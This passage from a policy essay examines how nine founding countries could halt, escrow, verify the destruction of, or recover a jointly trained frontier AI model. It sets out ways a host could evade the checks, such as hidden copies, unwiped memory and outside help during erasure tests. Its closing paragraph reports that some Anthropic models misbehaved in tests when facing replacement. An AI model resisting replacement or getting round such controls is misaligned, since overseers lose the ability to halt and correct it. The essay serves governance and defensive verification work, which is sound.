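The measure that lasted was the one that ruined an essential, hard-to-replace part. Seals let other governments see what was happening but could not stop it, and they depended on the host's continued consent to inspections. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to its nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, and that another war began in February 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,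 its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but not let it inspect.

Seals would be even weaker protection for a model, because people can copy data. Inspectors could count North Korea's fuel rods, and nobody could remove the plutonium while leaving the rods intact in the pool. An intact seal on a hard drive proves only that nobody has opened it since inspectors sealed it, and the host may have copied the weights before then.

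Nuclear material also retains evidence of how it was produced. In 1992 and 1993, the IAEA compared samples of North Korea's plutonium with its waste and found that they did not match, which indicated that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. A copied file, by contrast, is identical to the original and contains no record of how many copies exist. Sealing the drives after a halt therefore cannot rule out earlier copies, so inspectors would have to watch every machine that handles readable weights, starting on the first day of training.

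A host could also use a seized model sooner than North Korea could use its fuel rods. Extracting plutonium from the rods took North Korea half a year, but a host with readable weights could load them within hours. It could do so before the partners detected a broken seal, so detection would give them warning only of the training that followed.

### What the agreement has to settle

An escrow agreement must state the condition for releasing the model and who certifies that it has been met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous AI development until it can proceed without catastrophic risks, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. A council initially made up of only the United States and China would govern the agreement. The paper also cites a public statement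 calling for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be developed safely. No test can settle whether such a consensus exists, so whoever interprets the condition would in effect decide when to release the model.

The founders could separate the technical finding from the decision. Suppose they halted the run because the model had tried to escape from its test environment. A panel of engineers from outside the host country and the company building the model could certify that a new environment had passed specified tests, and the founders would then vote on whether that was enough to release the checkpoint. A simple majority of votes would let the United States approve the release alone, so the agreement should require at least as many founders to approve a release as to decrypt the checkpoint.

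The parties may never agree on whether to restart. If the escrow agreement sets no deadline, the model stays locked, which favours those who oppose a restart. How a deadline changes the incentives depends on what happens when it passes.

Suppose the custodian must release the model after two years unless the founders agree otherwise. If the United States wants to resume training, it can reject every compromise and wait. Founders who want the run to stay halted have a reason to sabotage the release, and any four of them could do so by destroying their key shares. If the custodian must instead destroy the model after two years, opponents of a restart can stall, while the United States has a reason to copy the files or seize the machines before the deadline.

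A deadline that only forces a new vote avoids both problems. The model would stay locked until six founders agreed to open it or a similar majority agreed to destroy it. This rule still favours the opponents of a restart, but so does any halt that stays in force until the partners lift it. The partners also give up less by waiting as training methods improve and the half-trained model loses value. Long deadlines offer little security in any case. Under Iran's agreement, Natanz was to be the country's only enrichment site for 15 years, but Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in less than four.

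Some cryptographic methods could make release automatic. A *time-lock puzzle* hides a key behind a calculation in which the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. Using more machines doesn't speed this up, because each squaring needs the result of the last. With N = 77, a starting value of 2 and five squarings, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4. The puzzle's creator has a shortcut, because knowing that 77 is 7 × 11 lets them work out that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 30 steps. Five squarings give 2³², which leaves the same remainder as 2², or 4. With a large enough N, nobody else can find the factors and use this shortcut.

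Time-lock puzzles are poorly suited to a halt. Nobody can extend the lock if the danger persists, and the puzzle's creator can open it immediately. The opening date is also uncertain. In 1999, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years, but the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. The country with the fastest chips would get the key first, and in a shared project that would probably be the host.

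The agreement must also cover the loss of a custodian. If a government seizes one of the nine sites, it gets one encrypted piece, and the other eight can still rebuild the file. If it seizes a key share, the remaining holders should renew their shares at once. A custodian that wants to leave should first hand over its material to a successor. It should also provide a proof of erasure, a demonstration that it has overwritten its memory, though it could still have another copy.

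In December 2002, North Korea told the IAEA that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States and no business of the agency's. An escrow agreement should therefore give the custodian rights of its own that survive a quarrel among the founders. North Korea also left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day's notice, although the treaty requires three months. It had given notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal took effect, and then let the last day run out in January 2003. The founders could prevent this by stating that the full notice period starts again after a suspended withdrawal, and that a country must still leave the model in escrow after it withdraws.

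## Verified destruction: what can be proved about erased data

Escrow keeps a halted model available for a later restart, so someone could seize or steal it. The nine founders could destroy the model instead, but they would then have to repeat 60 days of training to resume. Each founder would therefore want to be sure that the others had not kept a copy.

A government that says it has destroyed the model may be making any of three claims, some much easier to check than others.

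| Claim | Best available evidence | What the partners must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| This device no longer holds the model | Watching its destruction, or a proof of erasure | That the device has no memory they don't know about |
| Nobody can read the known copies | Destruction of enough key shares | That nobody recorded a key beforehand |
| No copy exists anywhere | Indirect evidence only | That nobody ever copied the readable weights |

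### Erasing and destroying drives

The usual reference for erasing storage is the US guideline NIST SP 800-88. Its second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), came out in September 2025. The July draft of that revision describes three methods. To *clear* a drive, its owner overwrites everything that the normal interface can reach, which stops simple recovery tools. To *purge* it, the owner uses a method such as the drive's built-in erase command to make recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, and can usually reuse the drive. To *destroy* it, the owner burns or melts it.

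Clearing is too weak for a halted model, because flash drives contain more memory than their users can reach. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB, but the user can reach only 900 GB. Overwriting may miss old data in the other 124 GB, and the hidden areas of 17 such drives could hold all 2 TB of the model's weights. A built-in erase command can reach this hidden area, but the partners would have to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. Shredding is not safe either, as drives now store data so densely that the draft recommends shredding and pulverizing only for the least sensitive data.

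The guideline assumes an owner who wants the data gone. In a halted project, the host that erases the drives may be the very party that wants to keep the model, so its signed certificates would prove little. Inspectors would have to follow the drives themselves:

1. From the first day of training, they record the serial number of every drive that enters a data centre.
2. After the halt, they watch technicians remove the drives.
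3. They watch the drives burn or melt.
4. They check every serial number against the list.

This proves that the listed drives no longer hold the model, but it proves nothing about unlisted drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn ordinary organisations about the same gap. If an organisation loses track of its drives, its records show only that it sanitized certain drives, not whether it sanitized all of them.

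### Destroying the keys instead of the files

*Cryptographic erasure* destroys the key to an encrypted file and leaves the file in place. On a self-encrypting drive, this takes a fraction of a second. It also works on copies the partners cannot reach, such as an encrypted checkpoint that the host has hidden or refuses to hand over.

If the founders have divided the key under a six-of-nine rule, four of them have to destroy their shares:

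1. The founders stop renewing and replacing key shares.
2. Four founders each destroy every copy of their share, including backups and shares from before earlier renewals.
3. The other five founders now have one share too few, so they cannot work out the key or calculate a sixth share.

Destroying three shares is not enough, because the six remaining holders could still decrypt the checkpoint or use their shares to calculate replacements for the missing three.

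No founder can prove to the others that it has destroyed its share of the key, a 32-byte number, because it could have kept a copy. But if all nine claim to have destroyed their shares, the key is gone as long as four are telling the truth. Four founders that trust one another can therefore erase the checkpoint without trusting the United States or the other four.

Destroying the key shares would come too late if six founders had already combined theirs in secret, or if the host had recorded a checkpoint's file key. NIST's draft guideline advises against relying on cryptographic erasure when an organisation has backed up its keys or put them in escrow, unless it is highly confident about how it stored and managed them. According to NIST (2025), the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. A shared project deliberately divides its key among several parties,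 so it would need good records from the start.

The founders should also destroy the encrypted files they can reach, in case a future quantum computer breaks the encryption.

### Proving that a machine has no room for the model

Burning 100,000 AI chips would destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware that the partners may want to use for something else. A *proof of erasure* lets them check that a machine has overwritten its memory. Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* in 2010, for cheap sensors that might contain malicious software. If a device has a known amount of memory and has filled it with random numbers, it has no room for anything else, because random numbers can't be compressed.

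1. The verifier sends the device as many random numbers as it can store.
2. The device writes them into its memory, overwriting what was there.
3. The last few numbers serve as a key. The device uses them to calculate a checksum of all the others.
4. The device returns the checksum, and the verifier compares it with its own result.

The key has to come last. Suppose the numbers are 4, 11, 7 and 2, the key is 3, and the checksum is

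4·3 + 11·3² + 7·3³ + 2·3⁴ = 462

which leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 17. A device that knew the key from the start could add up the terms as the numbers arrived, keeping only a running total (12, then 9, 11 and 3) and throwing each number away. It would pass the test with most of its old data intact. If the key arrives at the end, the device must have stored all four numbers. An ordinary checksum without a key has the same weakness, because the device can calculate it while the data streams past.

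Perito and Tsudik tested a way to prove erasure on a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory, by overwriting the memory with random data and verifying it with a checksum. Sending the data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest of three checksum methods took another 28. The proof assumes that nobody has modified the hardware, since hidden extra memory could hold the old data. It also assumes that the device gets no outside help during the test, since it could otherwise store the random data on another machine and keep the old data. A host that seized the hardware could try to break either assumption.

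### The same test on 100,000 chips

Suppose the project has 100,000 chips with 192 GB of memory each, or 19.2 petabytes (PB) in total. The verifier must send each chip different numbers. If all the chips received the same numbers, one chip could store them and calculate the answer for the others while they kept the model.

Sending 19.2 PB over a single 400-gigabit-per-second connection would take 4.4 days. With 100 connections, it would take 64 minutes. If every chip had its own connection, it would take four seconds, but the verifier would have to produce 5 PB of random numbers per second. Computing the checksums would add about four seconds if each chip processed 50 GB per second, since all the chips can work at once.

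The verifier can avoid the transfer by sending each machine a short seed from which it calculates the filling itself. But a dishonest operator could then keep the model and have the machine recalculate whichever numbers the verifier asks for. The engineering company Amodo Design has tested a remedy, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. In the remedy, each number in the filling depends on many others, so recalculating one takes a long series of steps. The verifier asks for numbers at random locations and allows one millisecond for each answer. In that time, the test machine's main processor can do 40,900 steps, but recalculating a number takes at least 65,536.

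This security makes filling the memory slow. The simplest way to fill 140 GB would take 61 hours, because the processor would have to calculate about 2,000 numbers for each one it kept. Dividing the memory into small sections with shorter calculations reduced the estimate to 43 minutes for a "GB200 tray", a server with four Nvidia chips. All 25,000 trays could do this at the same time, so the whole cluster would also need about 43 minutes, plus the time for the questions, which samdorey has not yet estimated.

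Disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo's test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second but slowed after about 12 GB and averaged about 160 MB per second. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of disk space in a tray would take over 24 hours. Wiping the cluster would therefore take roughly an hour without disks and a day with them. A project that wants to wipe its machines quickly should keep the disks in separate storage servers.

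These are extrapolations, because nobody seems to have published a test on a cluster. Amodo wiped over 1,900 of the 2,000 MB of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with an attached drive. It also measured speeds on server hardware with Nvidia H200 chips.

The machines also have to be full at the same time. If technicians wiped one disk after another, a host could move the model from a disk not yet wiped to one that had already passed. Likewise, if the American site passed the test on Monday and the Japanese site on Tuesday, someone could send a copy from Japan to the United States on Monday night.

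### How little memory a hidden model needs

The 2 TB of weights would take up only about 0.01% of the cluster's memory. If a verifier tested 1,000 chips completely and ignored the rest, a host could hide the model on 11 chips with a 90% chance of escaping detection.

It is better to check a little of the data on every chip. Perito and Tsudik suggest checking a random tenth of a device's blocks. By their formula, this would expose a device that had kept 1% of its old data about 99.4% of the time (they print 99.94%, apparently by mistake). In the cluster, checking one random block on each chip would be enough. A host that kept the model by spreading it evenly across the chips would need 20 MB on each, and the 100,000 checks would have a 99.997% chance of hitting at least one missing block.

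No machine can overwrite all its memory, however, because the program that does the wiping needs some of it. Samdorey expects the unwiped part to be less than 1 GiB. At that limit, 25,000 trays would have 27 TB unwiped in total, enough to hold both the weights and the optimizer state. Hiding the weights alone would require only 80 MB per tray.

Perito and Tsudik propose including the program's working memory in the checksum, since an honest device's working memory depends only on what the verifier sent. If inspectors are in the building, they can more simply switch off the power. AI chips' memory loses its contents without electricity, normally within seconds or minutes. Disks keep their data, so inspectors would still have to wipe or destroy them. Proofs of erasure are most useful when inspectors cannot get into the building or cannot be sure that the power is off.

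Outside help is the harder problem, because AI chips have very fast connections to other machines. In principle, timing can reveal such help. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, estimates that a server needs 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds to read its own memory, but one to two microseconds to fetch data from another machine. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a verifier on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing, so for now it would be safer to unplug the cables that connect the server to other machines.

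Other researchers have looked at less demanding checks. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, use the speed of a calculation to infer whether data is in a chip's own memory, even if the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it. They present their measurements as heuristic indicators of what a chip is doing, not as proofs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a secure processor next to each chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the chip's owner had declared. That could show that a chip is not currently training the halted model, but it wouldn't find a copy on a disconnected disk.

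### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Two hosts could both melt the listed drives, wipe all their chips, let inspectors search the building and pass every test, even if one of them had copied the weights to a drive a month earlier and taken it away. Copying does not change the original, so tests of the machines cannot distinguish the two hosts, and any test that accepts the honest host must also accept the one that took a copy.

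Even with a better protocol or faster inspections, inspectors could not prove that no copy of the erased data exists. They can reduce the uncertainty by monitoring people, drives and cables from the first day, but this only provides evidence about opportunities to make a copy. They would have to argue that nobody could have taken 2 TB out of the building unnoticed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as ways to uncover undeclared AI work. These methods need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many accomplices a government needs and how loyal they are, and hiding a drive that holds a copy of the data takes very few. The paper's other methods monitor chips and are designed to detect work that uses thousands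 of them over several months. A stored copy uses no chips, so these methods could detect it only once someone started training with it.

### Certified deletion

Quantum physics offers a way around the copying problem for data that its holder has never been able to read. In 2020, the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described an encryption method that lets the recipient of an encrypted message prove they have deleted it. The sender stores bits in quantum states, such as single photons polarised either upright or diagonally. Anyone who measures a photon the wrong way gets a random result and destroys the original bit. Nobody can reliably copy a photon without knowing which way the sender prepared it.

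1. The sender encodes random bits in the photons, choosing upright or diagonal at random each time and keeping the choices secret.
2. It uses the upright bits to scramble the message. The diagonal bits serve as traps.
3. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon diagonally. This reveals the trap bits and destroys the upright ones.
4. The recipient reports all the results, and the sender checks the traps.

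A recipient who measured the photons upright to save the message would get each trap right only half the time. With 100 traps, the chance of passing the check would be about one in 10³⁰. Once the check has succeeded, the recipient cannot read the message even if it later obtains the decryption key. This is impossible with ordinary encrypted data, because the recipient can always keep a second copy and wait for the key.

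The quantum guarantee of deletion ends once the recipient decrypts the message, which then becomes ordinary data. AI chips can compute only with ordinary data, so no quantum certificate could cover the weights after 60 days of training. The method would be better suited to a key share that nobody needs to read during a halt. But the holder would have to preserve fragile quantum states for months or years, and existing quantum memories lose them far sooner.

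### Destroying only part of what a restart needs

The founders may prefer to destroy only part of the training state so they can still study the model or resume more quickly. The table shows how long a restart after the halt on day 60 would take, assuming the destruction works and nobody has a hidden copy.

| What the founders destroy | United States alone | All founders together | Can the United States train the halted model further? |
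|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 days | 40 days | Yes |
| Optimizer state | About half a day more | About five hours more | Yes |
| Checkpoints since day 40 | 120 days | 60 days | Only the version from day 40 |
| Six of the 96 layers | 80 to 200 days | 40 to 100 days | After repairing it |
| Everything | 200 days | 100 days | No |

Destroying the optimizer state achieves almost nothing, since the weights are nearly as useful without it. Destroying recent checkpoints makes sense if the founders halted the run because of something the model learned after day 40 and consider the earlier version safe. They would keep most of their work, while the United States would need another 40 days to get back to where the run stopped.

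If the founders have divided the model's layers among their countries, one of the smaller founders could destroy its six layers. How much this delays a host depends on whether the host can repair the gap, so the delay would be more reliable if several founders destroyed their layers.

Full destruction delays a restart by the United States alone by twice as many days as it delays a restart by the founders together. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the founders are to want the model back.

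Partial destruction is also harder to carry out cleanly. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer wiping a whole drive, because data from one part may have spilled into another. Encryption helps if different parts have different keys. With one joint key for the entire run, destroying four shares would make every checkpoint unreadable. If the founders instead created a new joint key every ten days, they could erase the checkpoints from one period and keep the others, with little extra work beyond keeping track of more shares.

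### Whether to destroy the model before agreeing on the cause

In the first hours of a halt, the founders may not know whether the model was dangerous or a sensor was faulty. If they destroy everything and the alarm turns out to be false, they lose 60 days of training, along with evidence that investigators might need. If they wait, the host has time to make a copy.

A memory wipe is too slow to win that race. It takes at least 43 minutes, and a host can copy the weights over a 10-gigabit connection in 27. Switching off the power takes seconds. It also does much less damage, because it erases the readable weights in the chips' memory but leaves the encrypted checkpoints on the disks. The founders can therefore destroy the readable copies at once and decide about the encrypted ones later:

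1. They cut the power and the outside connections at every site at the same time, and stop contributing key shares.
2. Inspectors wipe or destroy every drive that may have held readable weights.
3. The encrypted checkpoints stay in escrow while engineers investigate.
4. The founders vote on whether to resume, keep waiting or destroy their key shares.

If nobody has a readable copy or a recorded file key, the host can copy little during the wait except files it cannot open. The remaining danger is that the host obtains five more key shares through pressure or theft. This danger grows the longer the founders wait, but destroying four shares ends it.

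But if the host already has a readable copy, destruction makes the other founders worse off. They would lose access to the model, including the chance to study what it can do, and the host would be the only country that still had it. Before destroying anything they cannot replace, they should look for signs of earlier copying, though finding none would not prove that no copy exists.

Since any four founders can destroy their shares without waiting for a vote, the agreement should state whether a founder may do so before the investigation ends.

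## Recovering from crashes, false alarms and lost keys

The founders could lose the model by accident as well as by destroying it. If a fault corrupts the last checkpoint, or too many founders lose their key shares, they will have to repeat 60 days of training. To avoid this, they need backups and quick ways to restart. But a quick way for the partners to restart may also let a host restart quickly on its own.

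### How often large runs fail

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training a model with 405 billion weights on about 16,000 chips. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and about 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent over 90% of the time on useful training because software handled almost all the restarts. Staff had to do significant work by hand only three times.

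Larger runs fail more often, because the chips work in step and one fault can stop them all. Meta engineers describe the problem at six times that size in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). With 32,000 chips, they lost only 3 to 5% of their training time. With 100,000, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to recover from each, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Other estimates of the time between failures in clusters of roughly this size range from 14 minutes, a projection cited in *Leto*, to 30 minutes, cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026).

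Lablup, an infrastructure company, also published records from a much smaller run on 504 chips, which broke down every 56 hours on average. Each breakdown wiped out about an hour of work, and loading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes. Software tried to restart the run 73 times in 12 series of automatic retries, and only four of the series succeeded. A rule that let the machines open a checkpoint only once per crash would therefore be too strict.

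### How many copies this creates

If a training system saves too rarely, each crash destroys a lot of work. If it saves too often, it spends its time saving. Suppose each save stops training for δ minutes, the system saves every T minutes, and the run fails every M minutes on average. Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and costs T/2 minutes of work, or a fraction T/(2M) of the time. The total is

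δ/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives the standard rule for how often to save:

T = √(2δM)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and failures come 186 minutes apart, the interval T between checkpoints is √372, or about 19 minutes. At that rate, a run would produce some 4,000 checkpoints in 54 days. Actual intervals vary. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, whose developers saved every 48 minutes. Lablup saved every 134 minutes in the main phase of its run, although the rule gives 45.

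Suppose the nine-country project has 100,000 chips and a failure every 18 minutes. If each save takes one minute, the rule gives an interval of six minutes between saves, so the project would write 14,400 checkpoints by day 60, or about 200 petabytes (PB). It would also lose a third of its time to saving and repeating work. Faster saves would reduce that loss but make it worthwhile to save more often. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, can save after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

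A halt must cover every checkpoint that hasn't been deleted, and each backup the partners permit makes a forbidden copy easier to explain away. A crashed run needs only the latest intact checkpoint, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping the last three and deleting older ones automatically. In the example, that leaves 42 TB instead of 200 PB. Some developers keep far more. Lablup detected 523 saves in 55 days, and storage use grew by about 510 TB, mainly because of checkpoints. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports 360 saved checkpoints for a model with 65 billion weights.

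Newer recovery systems copy the training state from the memory of other machines. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues built, 10 to 20 groups of chips each hold the complete state and train on different data:

1. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the others carry on.
2. The group gets a replacement chip and copies the latest state from a healthy group.
3. While it is copying, the group has no training results to contribute, so it sends an update of zero.
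4. When the groups combine their updates at the end of the step, they all arrive at the same weights.

This cut the interruption from ten minutes to three and raised useful time to 80%. Amazon's cloud division introduced a commercial service that also copies state from healthy machines (AWS, 2025, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training*).

Such a system relies less on stored checkpoints to recover from crashes. Meta's system writes one only every 100 steps, about every 33 minutes, and uses it only when the whole system has to reboot. The founders could therefore control stored checkpoints strictly without slowing most crash restarts. They would still need stored checkpoints, because spare copies cannot hide failures indefinitely, as *SPARe* (2026) notes about its own method.

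However, the copies in memory are readable, and the recovery software restarts training automatically. *Leto* keeps the training state in memory that survives a crash of the training program, and has a replacement program ready to take over. If the founders tried to halt such a run by ending the training program, the system could treat this as a crash and restart training. They would have to stop the recovery software as well, or cut the power.

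### Crashes, mistaken halts and long halts

The founders may need to recover the model in three quite different situations.

| Situation | How soon they need it | What has to survive | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash during the run | Within minutes, dozens of times a day | The latest training state | Nobody, as software handles it |
| Halt that proves mistaken | Within hours or days | The full training state and the machines | Six founders |
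| End of a long halt | After months or years | The weights and at least six key shares | Six founders |

Crashes, false alarms and lost keys need different rules. With a failure every 18 minutes, the run would crash 4,800 times in 60 days, so the machines must have permission to restart without asking nine governments. If that permission remained valid after a halt, the host could use it to restart the halted run.

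After a mistaken halt, the partners will want to resume training exactly where it stopped. If a halt has lasted several years, resuming at the exact point hardly matters, because training can continue without the optimizer state. The greater danger by then is that officials have retired, governments have changed and nobody knows where the key shares are.

### Temporary keys for crash restarts

The founders could give the machines a temporary key for recovering from crashes and keep the shares of their permanent key offline. This design is untested and assumes protected chips that run only a program all the founders have approved.

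1. The chips share a temporary key, which never leaves their protected memory.
2. For each checkpoint, the system encrypts the file key twice, once with the temporary key and once with the founders' permanent key.
3. After a crash, a restarted chip proves that it is running the approved program and gets the temporary key from another chip. It can then open the latest checkpoint.
4. The founders' servers regularly sign renewals. Each renewal needs six signatures and allows at most 180 further steps, which take an hour.
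5. To halt the run, at least four founders stop signing. When the steps run out, the chips stop training and delete the temporary key.

From then on, only the permanent key can open the checkpoints, and using that key again takes six founders. The chips count steps rather than time because the host could tamper with a clock. If the host froze the chips before the steps ran out, it could later finish at most one hour of training.

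This design keeps only the signing keys online, whereas a design in which servers contribute key shares after every crash must keep those shares online. A thief who stole six signing keys could prolong the run on the approved chips but could not open a checkpoint anywhere else.

The design still fails if the host secretly broke into a protected chip before the halt, because the host could then copy the temporary key.

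If every site lost power at the same time, the temporary key would be lost and the founders would have to fetch their offline shares. This would be inconvenient after an accident, but it also means that cutting power everywhere halts the run immediately.

Engineers also stop training deliberately to change code or data. Wan and colleagues count 9,582 of these manual restarts on ByteDance's platform in three months, about 17% of all incidents. A host could use such a change to train the model for a different purpose, so the founders would have to approve every new version of the program. ByteDance holds some changes until the next failure and applies them during the restart. The founders could review changes in batches and apply them the same way.

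### When a cut cable looks like a halt

If signatures stop arriving at the American site, the founders may have called a halt, or a ship's anchor may have cut a cable. The chips cannot detect which happened, so they will stop in either case.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system that keeps training when connections fail. In simulations with eight groups of chips, at least one group was training practically all the time, even with over a million chips. A host could defeat a halt in such a system by unplugging its own cables. The partners' run must therefore stop when contact is lost, and they have to accept some false alarms.

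Isolated delays should cause few false alarms. Suppose each founder's server has a 1% chance of missing any hourly deadline. If all nine had to sign, the run would stop about twice a day. If six signatures are enough, the run would stop only if four servers missed the same deadline, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening even once in 60 days. The servers can also sign early and try again if a signature gets lost. ByteDance's monitoring system similarly raises an alarm only after a network switch fails to respond to two checks 30 seconds apart.

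A cable failure at the host's site is harder to deal with because it can block every foreign signature at once. The founders could lay cables along separate routes. They could also let each renewal last a day, but this, like a long chip licence, would give a host that ignored a halt more time to train.

Separate deadlines for training and for the key would be better. The chips could stop training after an hour without a renewal but keep the temporary key for a day. *Leto* notes that even a brief outage can leave training programs stuck after the connection returns, so they have to restart. If the key were still valid, a late renewal would let them restart immediately. To halt the run permanently, four founders would send a signed order to delete the key at once. A host could block this order by cutting its cables, and would then have up to a day to attack a chip that still had the key. The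 chips would also need a clock that the host cannot slow down.

False alarms of this kind do little harm. A three-hour outage delays a 100-day run by two or three hours and leaves the checkpoints intact. But if lost contact also triggered the destruction of key shares, the founders could lose 60 days of training because of a cut cable.

Four founders that wanted to delay the run could withhold their signatures and blame the network. To limit how long they could pretend, the agreement could require each founder to declare within a day whether it is calling a halt.

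Alarms about the model's behaviour can be false too. Salpekar and colleagues report 37 interruptions from invalid numbers or *silent data corruption*, in which a chip miscalculates without reporting an error. They traced these to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. If a fault like this made a model behave strangely, the founders might halt the run and only learn days later that a chip had caused it.

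ByteDance accepts some false alarms. When its engineers cannot quickly find the faulty machine, they may remove a group of eight machines, although usually only one or two are defective. Wan and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a longer search would leave thousands of chips idle. The founders could similarly justify halting on weak evidence if they could resume quickly after a false alarm. If lifting a halt takes months of negotiation, they may hesitate to call one when it is needed.

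### Losing the model by losing the keys

Suppose each founder has a 5% chance of losing its key share during the halt, and that the losses are independent. If opening the model takes all nine shares, the chance that every share survives is 0.95⁹, or 63%. The founders would therefore lose the model 37% of the time. Under a six-of-nine rule, they lose it only if at least four shares disappear. There are 126 ways to choose four founders out of nine, so the chance of exactly four losses is

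126 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁵ = 0.061%

Five or more losses add only 0.003%, for a total of about 0.06%.

Experts lose keys too. On 21 November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) announced that it could not decrypt the result of its election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. Two had done their share of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key (Schneier 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association voided the election and scheduled a new one, in which any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. It also promised a written procedure for trustees, and Yung resigned as a trustee for the election.

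The new two-of-three rule makes a lost key much less harmful, but a reader commented under Schneier's post that two trustees can now collude. Another reader suggested requiring three keys out of five. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost, a three-of-three rule fails 14% of the time, two-of-three 0.7% and three-of-five 0.1%. Three-of-five is as hard to abuse as the original rule because three trustees would still have to collude. The founders could similarly add two neutral key holders and require seven shares out of 11. This would reduce the chance of losing the model from 0.06% to 0.01%, and a host would need six partners instead of five.

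The association could simply ask its members to vote again, whereas the founders would have to train the model again.

Losses may not be independent, however. If all nine founders kept their shares on the same type of device, a faulty update could erase all nine shares. A 1% chance of this would raise the overall risk under the six-of-nine rule to about 1.1%, roughly 17 times the risk if losses were independent. No more than three founders should use the same device or software, so that the other six could still open the model if that device or software failed.

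Lost shares and refusals to cooperate add up. The table assumes a six-of-nine rule and a 5% chance that each of the remaining founders loses its share.

| Founders that refuse | Chance that the others cannot open the model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| One | 0.6% |
| Two | 4.4% |
| Three | 26% |
| Four | 100% |

Refusal is supposed to block a restart, so the last row shows the rule working as intended. With three refusals, the other six founders have enough votes to resume, but losing even one share would prevent them from doing so.

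To detect lost shares, the founders could encrypt a harmless message with the public key every year and check that each of them can help decrypt it. If a share is missing, the holders of six others can replace it. If the 5% risk is spread over a five-year halt and the founders replace lost shares every year, the chance of losing the model falls from 0.06% to less than 0.001%. Each founder could also keep a second copy of its share, but this would give thieves another target.

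### Keeping checkpoints to investigate and repair

Deleting all but the last three checkpoints limits the number of copies but makes it harder to find out what went wrong. In the example, these three cover only about 18 minutes of training. If the founders also kept the weights from the end of each day, they could trace when a dangerous behaviour appeared. They would test the model from day 30 and then, depending on the result, the one from day 15 or day 45. If the behaviour persisted once it had appeared, six tests would identify the day it began. The 60 sets of 16-bit weights would take 120 TB. The system should encrypt the file keys for these daily weights only with the permanent key, since the weights are not needed for crash restarts.

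Checkpoints can also expose faulty hardware. Salpekar and colleagues made servers repeat the same training steps and compared the checkpoints, which should have been identical. A server whose checkpoint differed was probably miscalculating.

The founders can examine the halted model without the host's data centre, because two ordinary eight-chip servers in a neutral country would have enough memory to run it slowly. Inspectors would have to guard these servers and wipe them afterwards, because opening the checkpoint creates a readable copy.

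Testing a repair needs more care. After changing the code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes rerun the last several steps to check that the results still match bit for bit. In two large runs, they resolved 7% and 11% of incidents by returning to an earlier version of the code. If the problem lies in what the model has learned, however, the founders can only test a repair by training the model further, which the halt forbids without consent. A host could also call its restart a test, so the agreement should define permitted tests, for example by limiting the number of steps and requiring that tests take place at a jointly run site and that the resulting weights be destroyed.

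The company that develops the model may have its own reasons to preserve it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to keep old models available for research and possible future use. It also cites the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences, and the safety concern that some of its models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

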